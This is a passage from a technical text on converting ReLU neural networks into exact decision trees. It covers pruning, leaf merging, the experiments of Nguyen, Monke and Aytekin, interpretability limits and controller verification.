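All the reductions so far preserve the network's output values, provided the comparisons are exact. If only the decision matters, a program can also merge leaves that have different functions but the same label. The merged tree still gives the same decision as the network for every input, but it no longer gives the score or probability behind that decision.

Suppose the decision in the running example is yes when y > 1/2. Adding this test to the five-leaf tree splits three of its leaves, at x = 3/4, 5/4 and 5/2, so the tree now has seven tests and eight leaves. The decision is yes only for 3/4 < x < 5/4 and for x > 5/2, so three tests and four leaves are enough. A diagram needs only two leaves, yes and no.

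Deleting redundant tests without changing their order removes only the comparisons with 1/2 and 2, which leaves five tests and six leaves. The comparisons with 1 and 3/2 become redundant only after those with 3/4 and 5/4 have moved above them. The final tree works for only one cut-off, so changing the cut-off from 1/2 to 0.6 means going back to the tree with the output values.

Chang and colleagues' small network with scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, b) has a similar redundancy. Class 1 wins on both sides of b = 0, so the test at b = 0.001 would be enough. The logical formula they derive from the tree contains only this test, although the tree also tests the sign of b.

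For networks with many classes, Schlüter and colleagues recommend making a separate diagram for each class. A diagram that only distinguishes 9 from the other digits can merge all the regions for the other nine, so it is typically much smaller than one for all ten classes. When the network's answer isn't 9, however, the diagram doesn't show which digit it chose.

Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) report sizes for diagrams of this kind in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*. They trained digit classifiers with five layers of ten units on 784-pixel images compressed to a few numbers each. They then built diagrams for a small box around a single image. The diagram had 51 nodes with two inputs, and about 4,600 with six inputs and a different image. The full tree for such a network would have at least 2^40 leaves, or about a trillion.

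These sizes reflect the combined effect of restricting the inputs, pruning and merging, so they don't show how much merging contributes. The compression used to keep the diagrams small also lowered accuracy, because it discards information. The classifier with two inputs classified only 46% of test images correctly and the one with six inputs about 74%, compared with 91% without compression.

Schlüter's larger experiment measured pruning alone, on 3,000 networks trained on six datasets with 4 to 30 inputs. Unreachable branches occurred in every type of network and became more common in deeper layers. In the first layer, they appeared only when the layer had more units than inputs, as the formula for one layer predicts.

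### Finding the smallest tree

With one input, the smallest tree is easy to find. A program goes through the pieces from left to right, joins neighbours that have the same function or label, and builds a search tree from the remaining borders. With two or more inputs, a test can cut through regions that don't need splitting, so the choice of test at the root affects how many leaves the tree needs.

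Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. In their problem, a tree identifies an object from a finite set, and an optimal tree uses the fewest tests on average from a given list. The problem for networks is somewhat different, since the tree must be correct for infinitely many inputs and we want to minimise its size. Merging regions is hard too. *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (2008) describes simplifying these systems as NP-hard, but gives two algorithms that find the smallest number of polyhedra when the regions are cells of a hyperplane arrangement. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an exact search may still be practical for a small network.

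In practice, fast search often matters more than having the smallest possible tree. In *Evaluation of Piecewise Affine Control via Binary Search Tree*, Tøndel, Johansen and Bemporad build a tree from a finished list of regions so that a controller can find the right formula with little computation. Search time grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. For the 39,835 regions of the ACAS Xu network, a perfectly balanced tree would have 16 levels, while the network has 300 hidden units. A real search tree may need more levels because its tests can split regions.

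Building the search tree can take too much time or memory. *Flexible Piecewise Function Evaluation Methods With Application to Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Bayat, Johansen and Jalali, 2011) modifies the method for such problems. A search tree of this kind still returns the exact output values, but its tests no longer follow the network's layers, so a path doesn't necessarily show which units are on.

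## Pruning by data and what it costs in exactness

Another way to prune the tree is to run a set of samples through the network and keep only the branches that at least one sample follows. This takes less computation than solving linear programs, and the tree never has more leaves than there are samples. But a branch that no sample follows may still be reachable, so the tree is only guaranteed to match the network on inputs whose activation patterns occur in the samples.

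### Losing a reachable branch

Suppose the samples in the running example are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.4. They produce four of the six reachable patterns:

- 0000 at x = 0
- 1000 from 0.1 to 0.5
- 1010 from 0.6 to 1
- 1110 from 1.1 to 1.4

For inputs above 1, the third unit's test is whether 3/2 − x is positive. Every sample that reaches this test passes it, so the tree has no leaves for the other two patterns, 1100 and 1101, which occur only when x ≥ 3/2.

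If the program deletes the test as though it were forced, x = 3 ends up in leaf 1110, where the formula 3 − 2x gives −3 instead of the network's output of 1, and nothing warns the user. If the program keeps the test and leaves the "no" branch empty, x = 3 reaches that branch and gets no output. This is safer, but the tree then has to keep every test that has the same result for all the samples that reach it. Some of these tests are forced, but it's impossible to tell which from the samples alone.

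The program can repair an empty branch when an input reaches it. For x = 3, it runs the network, finds the pattern 1101, and adds the missing branch with the leaf function x − 2. But x = 1.8 still has no leaf, because its pattern is 1100. Each repair adds only one pattern, and without linear programs there is no way to know when the tree is complete. Monke and colleagues point out that repairs require the original network's weights, so the network has to stay in memory alongside the tree.

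Aytekin suggests pruning the branches that no training example follows and treating later inputs that land there as invalid, if the application permits. An invalid result then warns that the input lies in a region with no training examples. This warning isn't a very reliable sign that an input is far from the training data, though. In the running example, x = 1.5 would be invalid although it is only 0.1 above the largest sample, while x = −1,000 would be valid because it shares a region with the sample at 0.

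Aytekin's network for y = x² has the same weakness. Its leftmost region covers every x below −1.16 and contains many training examples, so no input there would count as invalid. But at x = −10, the leaf function −3.67x − 3.22 gives about 33 instead of 100.

### The experiments of Nguyen and colleagues

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) made the most extensive comparison of exact and approximate trees in *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees*, the first version of the paper that became *Towards Interpretable ANNs*. They call their exact method EC-DT (exact-convertible decision tree). They trained 100 networks for each problem, and most of the networks overall had two hidden layers of five ReLU units.

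In one synthetic problem, the networks had to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a circle of radius √5, using only points from a narrow band around a quarter of the circle. Most of the other problems used standard datasets from a public repository. The later version of the paper covers 20 problems, including data from particle physics and from a simulated dog that herds sheep.

The exact trees had 100% fidelity on all 20 problems. The mean number of rules, one per leaf, ranged from about 10 to 282. Ten hidden units have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, but at most 638 can occur once we allow for first-layer units that are off, as in the bound of Serra and colleagues.

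Nguyen and colleagues compared the exact trees with two kinds of approximate tree. The first was C5, a standard algorithm for growing trees that test one input at a time, which they trained to imitate the network. The second was their own Extended C-Net, which works in four steps:

1. Run the samples through the network and record the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Train a C5 tree to predict the class from these outputs. Each of its tests compares one hidden unit with a threshold.
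3. Unfold the earlier layers exactly, as in EC-DT.
4. Use the effective weights to rewrite each threshold as a condition on the inputs.

For the decision y > 1/2 in the running example, the correct rule is h3 > 1/4 or h4 > 1/2, because the two units are never on together. Rewriting these thresholds in terms of x gives the known borders at x = 3/4, 5/4 and 5/2. But C5 estimates the thresholds from samples. If the samples nearest the first border are x = 0.7 and x = 0.8, where h3 is 0.2 and 0.3, any threshold between those two values separates them. A threshold of 0.22 would move the first two borders to 0.72 and 1.28. Extended C-Net is therefore an approximation, even though it rewrites the thresholds exactly.

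The table shows mean results for six of the problems. The exact tree has the same accuracy as the network.

| Problem | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C5 | Accuracy: Extended C-Net | Rules: exact tree | Rules: C5 | Rules: Extended C-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 93.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 13.4 | 38.7 | 11.1 |
| Room occupancy | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 13.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Breast tumours (wdbc) | 94.6% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 11.4 | 8.9 | 3.1 |
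| Skin colour | 94.4% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 28.9 | 48.3 | 7.7 |
| Balance scale | 95.1% | 78.0% | 92.3% | 20.4 | 19.0 | 9.2 |
| Satellite images | 89.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 80.9 | 70.8 | 38.6 |

For room occupancy, two or three simple rules do almost as well as the exact tree, so exactness gains little on typical inputs. Whether a balance scale tips left, tips right or stays level depends on products of weights and distances, so tests on a single input approximate the boundary poorly. Extended C-Net matches the network much more closely on this task, with half as many rules.

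These figures measure accuracy, or agreement with the true labels. The text of the later version repeats several of them as fidelity, or agreement with the network, which can differ from accuracy. On the balance scale dataset, accuracies of 95.1% for the network and 78.0% for C5 show only that the two agree on between 73% and 83% of inputs.

A faithful copy also keeps the network's mistakes. C5 trees trained directly on the skin data reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with a mean of 94.4% for the networks. An ordinary tree is therefore a better first choice for anyone who only needs a readable classifier. The exact tree is useful for finding out what a particular network does.

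### How long the rules are

The exact rules had an average of 11 conditions in problems with two classes, 10 with three classes, and 9 with more. Eleven is one condition for each of the 10 hidden units plus one for the class. The averages of 9 are harder to explain because they are below the number of hidden units. They hardly vary between datasets, which suggests that the conditions were counted differently rather than that the rules were simplified.

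C5's rules had only 1.2 to 5.0 conditions on average, but this figure isn't comparable with the exact tree's, because it must leave out redundant conditions that the exact tree's figure includes. C5's tree for the circle problem has 39 leaves, so its average path has at least five tests, yet Nguyen and colleagues give 1.9 conditions per rule. Most of the exact tree's 11 conditions for the same problem are also redundant, because with two inputs a region has at most four sides on average. Even without the redundant conditions, the exact rules would be harder to read than C5's, because each condition combines several inputs.

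The later version adds LIME, a stabilised variant called s-LIME, and Anchor, which looks for a short rule under which the network's prediction almost always stays the same. These methods explain one input at a time, so covering a whole dataset took far more rules than with EC-DT or Extended C-Net. On problems with easily separable classes, Anchor had about the same fidelity as the other methods.

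EC-DT can also explain a single input by following only that input's path. This took 0.0035 seconds on average and was faster than LIME, s-LIME and Anchor, which have to run the network on many artificial neighbours of the input.

The herding problem shows how a small loss of fidelity can matter. In one group of situations, the network and the exact tree both send the dog north, which lines it up with the flock and the furthest sheep, but Extended C-Net sends it south. Overall, the dog controlled by Extended C-Net succeeded less often and took more steps.

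Building the whole exact tree quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Nguyen and colleagues report that it took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and 24 days for 30. Every ten additional units multiply the time by about 1,000, or roughly 2^10, as expected of a program that writes out every pattern before pruning. At the same rate, 40 units would take about 67 years.

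### Why the tumour tree has so few rules

The mean for wdbc is 11.4 rules, which is surprisingly small. This dataset describes breast tumours by 30 measurements. With so many inputs, five first-layer units almost certainly produce all 32 of their patterns when the inputs are unlimited. The exact tree must then have at least 32 leaves, and more if the second layer splits any region.

The same problem appears with only two inputs. In the circle problem, the first layer alone divides the plane into more regions than the mean number of rules:

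| Units per hidden layer | First-layer regions | Mean number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 11 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 13.4 |

Removing contradictory rules can't explain these numbers if the inputs are unlimited. The three other possible explanations are limits on the inputs, units that never switch on, and how the trees were pruned.

Input limits could explain the circle problem, since some of the lines may miss the square that contains the points, but they are less likely to explain wdbc. Suppose the 30 inputs lie between 0 and 1, the biases are zero, and the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Wendel's theorem then gives a 99.995% probability that all 32 patterns occur within the limits. Training changes the weights, so this isn't proof, but the limits would have to be unusually restrictive to leave 11 rules.

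Dead units, which are off for every training example, are common in small ReLU networks. If two of the five first-layer units are dead, the training data produce at most eight first-layer patterns. But if the inputs are unlimited, a first-layer unit with any nonzero weight switches on for some input, so being dead on the training data doesn't make a branch unreachable. Dead units can shorten the tree only if the pruning uses input limits or samples.

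In the first version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues applied C5's "pessimistic pruning" to all their trees, including the exact ones. This method estimates each leaf's error rate from the training examples that reach it and adds a safety margin. It then replaces a subtree with a single leaf if doing so doesn't increase the estimated error.

The pruning seems to have removed whole rules without changing the others. Full pessimistic pruning would have replaced subtrees, making rules shorter and changing some predictions. But the wdbc rules have 11.00 conditions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the exact trees have the same accuracy as the networks on every problem.

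Most likely, the program deleted the rules that no sample followed, and dead units kept the number of remaining rules low. Input limits combined with units that are dead throughout the permitted range could give a similar result, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which happened. In either case, the 11.4 rules describe the network's behaviour on tumours like those in the data, and a tree for all possible inputs would be larger.

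### RENTT

Monke and colleagues build data-based pruning into the construction itself. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), never creates a branch without samples:

1. Run all samples through the first layer and list the distinct patterns.
2. For each pattern, compute the next layer's effective weights once and add a node that stores them, together with the samples that reach it.
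3. Extend the patterns with the answers from the next layer, and repeat until the output.

For networks with hidden layers of eight and four units, the trees that RENTT built to calculate how much each input contributes to the output had between 39 and 398 nodes, including leaves. The full tree has 8,191. Some tests in RENTT's trees have only one branch. The tree for the iris data, for example, has 114 nodes, whereas a tree whose tests all have two branches always has an odd number. Removing the one-branch tests could make the trees smaller, but removing a test is only safe if a linear program shows that its outcome is forced.

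The largest network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and predicted the type of forest on plots of land. Its tree was built from at most 581,012 samples and had 7,638,684 nodes. That is too many for anyone to read, but far fewer than the full tree, which would have 2^96 leaves, or about 8 × 10^28.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with the code for EC-DT on three small datasets. They fitted power laws in the number of hidden units to the measurements for the largest networks.

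| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of runtime | x^1.3 to x^1.5 | x^18.9 to x^19.0 |
| Growth of memory | x^1.7 to x^1.9 | x^8.6 to x^8.7 |
| Estimated runtime for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about 10^57 seconds |
| Estimated memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10^23 GB |

EC-DT and RENTT build different trees, so they aren't two ways of doing the same job. EC-DT starts by writing out all 2^x patterns of the x units, while RENTT adds at most one path per sample. With S samples, RENTT's tree has at most S leaves and S·x tests, so for a fixed set of samples its size grows at most linearly with the number of units. More samples can also make the tree larger, but the fitted curves only show the effect of adding units. A fairer test would compare RENTT with a program that uses linear programming to prune the tree as it grows.

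The estimates for 10,000 units are extrapolations from much smaller networks. EC-DT's estimate is also far too low, because a runtime that doubles with every unit doesn't follow a power law. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of such a runtime at x units is about 0.69x, which reaches 19 at about 27 units and keeps rising. Continuing the doubling from the 24 days for 30 units gives roughly 10^3,000 seconds for 10,000 units. Neither number has any practical meaning, but the gap between them shows that the fitted curve is a poor guide to the runtime for large networks. RENTT's estimate is more plausible, although its upper memory figure is more than six times the 96 GB in the workstation used for the experiments.

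### Why perfect fidelity doesn't prove equality

Monke and colleagues report the same accuracy or error for each network and its tree. This is a useful check for programming errors, but it can't reveal missing branches. They explain that the pruning keeps every pattern found in the training and test data, so every test input has a path. They clearly state that the tree is exact for these samples, but that a new input may have a pattern for which the tree has no path. They add that removing only impossible patterns would make the tree exact for unseen inputs too, but would take much more time and memory.

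Even with a separate test set, perfect fidelity only limits how often the tree and the network disagree. If they agree on n randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of all inputs from the same source. A fifth of the wdbc data is 114 tumours, so perfect agreement on them still allows a disagreement rate of up to about 2.6%.

This limit doesn't apply to inputs from elsewhere. In the circle problem, the training and test points all come from the band around the circle, so a tree with the wrong formula near the centre could have 100% fidelity on every such test set.

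The probability that a new input will find no path is roughly the share of samples that are alone in their region, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for predicting unseen categories. The forest tree probably has many such samples. A path through 96 units has at most 97 nodes, so a tree with 7.6 million nodes has at least 78,000 leaves, with fewer than eight samples each on average.

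For verification, even a very rare disagreement between the tree and the network can matter. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output of the running example can ever exceed 1. It can, because the network outputs 2 at x = 4. But in the tree built from samples between 0 and 1.4, with the missing branch left empty, the highest output is 1, at x = 1. Checking that tree would therefore give the wrong answer, and no number of test inputs from the same range would reveal the error.

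A finite number of tests can prove equality if they include enough points in every region. Two linear functions of d inputs are equal if they agree at d + 1 points that don't all lie on one flat surface of lower dimension. In the running example, 12 tests are enough, two in each of the six regions. But choosing these points requires a complete list of the regions, which samples alone can't provide.

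## What a person can read from the tree

How much a person can learn from an exact tree depends on its size and on how many inputs each test combines. Aytekin's two small networks, one with a single input and the other with two, are favourable cases. For larger networks, researchers disagree about whether an exact tree explains anything.

### A network that learned to square

The pruned tree of Aytekin's leaky ReLU network for y = x² has five leaves, with cuts at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1:

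| Inputs | Leaf function |
|---|---|
| x < −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 ≤ x < 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 ≤ x < 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| x > 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The output of a leaky ReLU network never jumps, so neighbouring leaf functions must agree where they meet. This gives a quick check on any printed tree:

| Cut | Formula on the left | Formula on the right | x² |
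|---|---|---|---|
| −1.16 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The small differences come from rounding the coefficients to two decimals.

The five formulas show several errors in the network's output. The lowest output is about −0.23, at x = 0.11, and the output is negative from x = −0.12 to x = 0.21, although no square is negative. The network also hasn't learned that x and −x have the same square, since it gives 0.88 for −1 and 0.64 for 1. Aytekin infers this asymmetry from the cuts alone, because the slope changes at every cut and the cuts aren't in mirrored pairs, as they would be for a symmetric function.

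Aytekin also concludes that the network loses accuracy as x moves beyond −1.16 or 1, where the regions have no outer limit. But the formulas show that the error grows steadily only beyond about −2.2 or 2.2. Both outer lines stay within about 0.4 of the parabola up to the ends of the training range at −2.5 and 2.5.

For a network with one input variable, a plot would show most of what the tree shows. The tree also gives the exact borders between regions and covers inputs outside the plotted range.

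### Two half-moons

Aytekin's second network separates two interlocking crescents of points. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers of two leaky ReLU units each, and a sigmoid output. The pruned tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Each leaf assigns class 0 or 1.

A path is a list of conditions that must all hold. One of the shorter paths leads to class 1:

- First unit on: x2 < 1.94 − 2·x1
- Second unit off: x2 ≤ 0.35 + 8·x1
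- Third unit off: x2 ≤ 0.42 − 0.96·x1

Each condition requires the point to lie below a line (or on it, for the last two), so the region is the area below all three.

Aytekin regards the bounded regions that agree with the training data as very reliable. Some unbounded regions help place the border between the classes but may extrapolate badly, and a few regions contain no training data. For example, one leaf for class 1 can receive only points with x1 below about −1.36. In the usual version of this dataset, no point has x1 below −1 before noise is added, so this leaf probably has no training examples. The tree puts the point (−2, −1.9) in this leaf and labels it class 1, although the nearest crescent belongs to class 0.

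Boundedness is only a rough guide to a region's reliability. The outer regions of the y = x² network are unbounded, yet fairly accurate wherever there was training data. Monke and colleagues' RENTT provides a more direct measure by storing the samples that reach each node. A user can see which regions had few examples and collect more data there.

### What the two trees cost to run

Aytekin also compares the cost of running each tree with that of running its network.

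| | y = x²: tree | y = x²: network | Half-moons: tree | Half-moons: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | 14 | 13 | 39 | 15 |
| Comparisons | 2.6 | 4 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Multiplications and additions | 2 | 16 | 8.2 | 25 |

The figures for y = x² are correct. The tree stores one number for each of its four cuts and two for each of its five leaf functions, for a total of 14. One leaf takes one comparison to reach and the other four take three each, so the average over leaves is 13/5 = 2.6 comparisons. But inputs don't reach all leaves equally often. For inputs spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, the average is about 2.5 comparisons, and inputs between 0 and 1 always need three.

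The half-moon figures have some errors. Averaged over its leaves, the printed tree takes 70/16, or about 4.4, comparisons. The 8.2 operations amount to two per comparison, but a test with two weights and a constant takes two multiplications and two additions. Counted the same way as for y = x², the tree needs 17.5 operations and the network 20. The tree therefore saves about an eighth of the arithmetic, not two thirds. It returns only a class, whereas the network also gives a probability.

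### What a leaf function means

Each coefficient in a leaf function gives the local change in the output per unit increase in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. In the running example, the leaf function at x = 0.75 is 2x − 1, so raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2.

The formula holds only inside its region. At x = 1.25 it would give 1.5, but the network outputs 0.5 because that input lies in the region where the function is 3 − 2x.

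A person who wants to understand a single prediction doesn't need the whole tree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present Re3, a tool that finds an input's activation pattern, computes only that region's formula, and reports which hidden units are on. They tested it on networks with 8 to 28 hidden units for tabular data and on a convolutional network for images. They consider extracting every region impractical for all but very small networks.

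Barua and colleagues advertise exact what-if analysis, in which a developer changes any input value and calculates the new output directly. The old formula is exact only while the activation pattern stays the same, as the example at x = 1.25 shows. If the change alters the pattern, the tool has to compute the pattern and the formula again.

### Leaf coefficients and other measures of importance

Monke and colleagues consider their exact trees "too complex to understand" without further simplification, so they summarise the leaf functions. They call an input's coefficient its effect, and the coefficient times the input's value its contribution. If a leaf function contains the term 3a and a is 0.2, the effect of a is 3 and its contribution is 0.6.

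A whole network is summarised by averaging the absolute contributions within each region and then averaging those results over the regions. Every region counts equally, so one with a single sample has as much influence as one with thousands. Effects are also averaged over the regions, but with their signs kept, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, the function |x| has slope −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so its average effect is zero if there is one region on each side.

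They then compared the contributions with the results of LIME and two other methods that explain individual predictions, SHAP and BreakDown. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory. BreakDown fixes the inputs at their actual values one after another and records how the average prediction changes.

On a network trained to compute |x|, RENTT found the correct slopes. SHAP and BreakDown gave the same contributions as RENTT minus 0.5, the average output. At x = 0.2, RENTT's contribution is 0.2, the amount the formula adds to the output for this input, while SHAP's is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, the output's difference from the average. LIME's values formed plateaus or a smooth curve, depending on its settings.

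For whole networks, Monke and colleagues used the function 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3. They criticise a method called Shapley effects for exaggerating the importance of x1, which it rated about 16 times as important as x2. But Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output, and variance grows with the square of a coefficient. If x1 and x2 vary equally and independently, the ratio should be 4² = 16, so the method's result is correct as a measure of variance, though not of the relative size of the coefficients.

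The differences were larger on real data. RENTT's contributions differed from those of the other local methods by about 150% to 550% on regression tasks and by about 1,700% to 10,400% on classification tasks, relative to the average size of the values. Part of the gap for classifiers may be due to scale, because RENTT's coefficients describe the scores before the softmax, whereas the other methods usually explain probabilities between 0 and 1.

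Monke and colleagues call their values the ground truth, but they acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that such a comparison may favour one of them. The leaf coefficients are certainly the correct local effects, but they aren't the right measure for every question about importance, such as which input matters most for accuracy.

In another experiment, Monke and colleagues applied each method to both the network and its tree, which should give the same explanations. BreakDown's results usually differed by less than 5% on regression tasks, but they differed by more than 200% on three classification datasets. The researchers conclude that existing methods depend on how a model is implemented.

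A simpler reason may be that the trees were missing branches, or that their output had a different form. These methods only query the model, so apart from random sampling they can't give different results for two models that answer every query identically. But the queries include artificial inputs that mix values from several samples, and RENTT's trees have no paths for activation patterns that are absent from the data.

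### How large a tree people can follow

The main argument for reading the exact tree is that every rule in it describes something the network does. Anyone can confirm a strange rule by running the network on inputs the rule covers, whereas a strange rule in a tree that only imitates the network may be an error in the imitation. Nguyen and colleagues add that interpretability could show which part of a poorly trained network is underperforming.

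The tree helps a reader only if it is small enough to follow. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about ordinary classification trees. Participants had to classify a case, explain a classification, check a claim against the tree or discover something new from it.

How hard participants found a question and how long they took to answer it depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf they needed. The number of leaves also mattered, especially when participants had to look for new knowledge, which requires scanning most of the tree. More than 90% of participants found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten.

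These results suggest that a large tree may still be useful for explaining one decision, because the reader needs to follow only one path. But Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves and warn against generalising to much larger ones. Even the half-moon tree, with 16 leaves, is outside that range.

People without technical training may find even much smaller trees difficult. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, some participants thought a tree with only two features and two layers was unnecessary on the first screen. One asked to see their own position on the branches, which is another reason to show a single path.

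Long paths are also hard to understand. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions for human understanding and reports that ordinary trees with a depth of up to 20 produced explanations well above it. The exact rules of Nguyen and colleagues have 9 to 11 conditions, which is at or above the limit. Removing redundant conditions helps most when there are few inputs. Gaines and Bi's result implies that a region has at most eight sides on average with four inputs, and at most 26 with 13.

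### Weighted sums without names

A path is harder to read than its length suggests because its tests are oblique. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes oblique trees as difficult to interpret on most datasets. *Constructing Interpretable Decision Trees Using Parallel Coordinates* (2020) argues that oblique rules make trees smaller but severely limit how well people understand them, and it proposes a more readable kind of oblique rule.

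There is little direct evidence from users. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, measuring accuracy, response time and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables, but all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. Monke and colleagues didn't test RENTT's explanations on users. According to a 2025 analysis they cite, fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate explainability with humans.

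In Piltaver and colleagues' study, participants preferred a tree with meaningful names to one with random names, by an average of 1.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. This is indirect evidence that a tree converted from a ReLU network may be hard to read, because a hidden unit's weighted sum has no ready-made name. A person can sometimes find one, such as "debt relative to income", but a sum of many inputs with mixed signs may not correspond to any familiar idea.

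Some trees with several inputs per test are easy to read. In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of a tree for a dataset about buying cars. The tree's first test rejects any car that holds fewer than three people or has a safety rating below medium. The tree has depth two and is about as accurate as an ordinary tree of depth three. *Bivariate Decision Trees* recommends using exactly two inputs per test, which usually makes trees much smaller than those with one-input tests.

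A decision tree learned from data is an alternative to a network, since a learning algorithm chooses its tests to suit the data. The tests in an exact conversion can't be chosen this way because they have to reproduce the network's function.

### What the tree leaves out

Another objection is that the tree hides structure that is visible in the network. Suppose a network computes the total distance between two lists of ten numbers:

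|a1 − b1| + |a2 − b2| + ... + |a10 − b10|

The network needs 20 hidden units, two for each absolute value, as in the earlier network for |a − b|. Anyone who notices that each pair performs the same operation can describe the whole network in one sentence.

The exact tree has to list every combination of signs, so even after merging it has at least 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, each a sum with a different combination of plus and minus signs. Each leaf is easy to read, but no single leaf shows that the function is a distance. Here the network's intermediate results explain the function better than the tree does.

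The network in the running example adds two shapes, a bump centred on x = 1 and a ramp that starts at x = 2. The tree divides the line into five intervals, and the reader has to notice that two of them form the two sides of one bump.

This objection depends on the hidden units computing something a person can recognise, and many researchers doubt that they usually do. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton argue that it "seems wise to abandon" attempts to understand a deep network through its individual hidden units. They instead use the network to train a separate tree that works in a completely different way. An exact tree keeps the hidden units' tests, so if those units make no sense to a person, the tests won't either.

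### Shorter explanations of a single decision

A path can contain conditions that are unnecessary for the decision, even when no other condition implies them. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree that tests x1 and then x2. The input (0, 1) follows the path x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and gets the answer 1. Since x2 = 1 alone guarantees that answer, x1 = 0 is not a reason for it, although the tree uses the test of x1 to reach the leaf.

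Carbonnel and colleagues study how to find a smallest sufficient set of inputs, in the sense that no input in the set can be left out. If those inputs keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever happens to the others. A simple algorithm finds such a set:

1. Start with all the inputs fixed at their actual values.
2. Free one input and check whether any leaf with a different decision has become reachable.
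3. If one has, fix the input again. Otherwise leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining input.

For trees with one-input tests, the check is fast. Carbonnel and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for multivariate tests in general, but their criterion for easier cases covers linear inequalities on real-valued inputs. Each check then needs at most one linear program per leaf, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the tree. (The tree itself may still be enormous.)

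In the half-moon tree, the point (2, 0.5) passes through five tests, each using both inputs, before it reaches class 1. If x2 can only lie between −0.5 and 1, then whenever x1 is 2, the first two units are off, the third and fourth are on, and the final test gives class 1. The value of x1 alone is therefore a sufficient explanation.

This kind of explanation applies to one input vector. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) also defines explanations that consist of some of the path's conditions rather than the input's exact values. These explanations apply to every input that satisfies those conditions.

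### Training a network for a readable tree

If the network hasn't been trained yet, reducing the number of inputs is one of the most effective ways to design for a smaller tree. A single layer of 16 units with four inputs can have up to 2,517 regions. Halving the number of units reduces this limit to 163, and halving the number of inputs reduces it to 137. Fewer inputs also make every test shorter.

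Making most of the weights zero shortens the tests without removing any input from the network, but the later layers need sparse weights as well as the first. Suppose a network has 13 inputs and five first-layer units that use two inputs each. A second-layer unit connected to all five can still have a test with ten inputs, while one connected to only two of them has a test with at most four. With ordinary ReLU, but not leaky ReLU, the tests are shorter on paths where some of those first-layer units are off.

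*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) penalizes the weights during training so that small decision trees can imitate the network more closely. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of regions in the exact tree, because a network may have many regions whose formulas hardly differ. A small imitation can ignore those differences, but an exact tree has to keep them all.

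The same paper warns against making the tree as small as possible. One of its trees for classifying mushrooms tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. Another has an average path length of 6.1 but shows which combinations of features lead to each prediction. The paper describes the second tree as more informative.

Sometimes the conversion shows that a simpler model would have been enough. Monke and colleagues found that some of their networks had become linear on the data, so one formula could replace the whole tree. For tasks that need a tree, learning one directly may give a smaller tree. *Literati* (2026) learns trees whose tests each use one input but are more flexible than a single threshold. On a dataset of rice grains, one of these trees with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40.

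## Using the tree to check and to run a controller

A controller reads the state of a machine and chooses its next action. Engineers may want proof that a controller always reaches its goal or never enters a dangerous state, but tests can't provide it because they cover only a finite number of starting states. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested a decision tree that balances a pole on a cart. Its average score was nearly perfect, but it failed within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million random starting states. If the controller is a small ReLU network, an engineer can run the proof on the network's exact tree.

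### Why a tree is easier to check

Verification software often works by contradiction. It writes a formula for the case where the machine starts in an allowed state, follows the controller and misses the goal. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If no such values exist, the controller always reaches the goal.

Chang and colleagues give the formulas for their small example network, whose three classes have scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, b). Here h is the hidden unit's output and u is the chosen class. The network needs four conditions:

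- h ≥ b and h ≥ 0
- h = 0 or h = b
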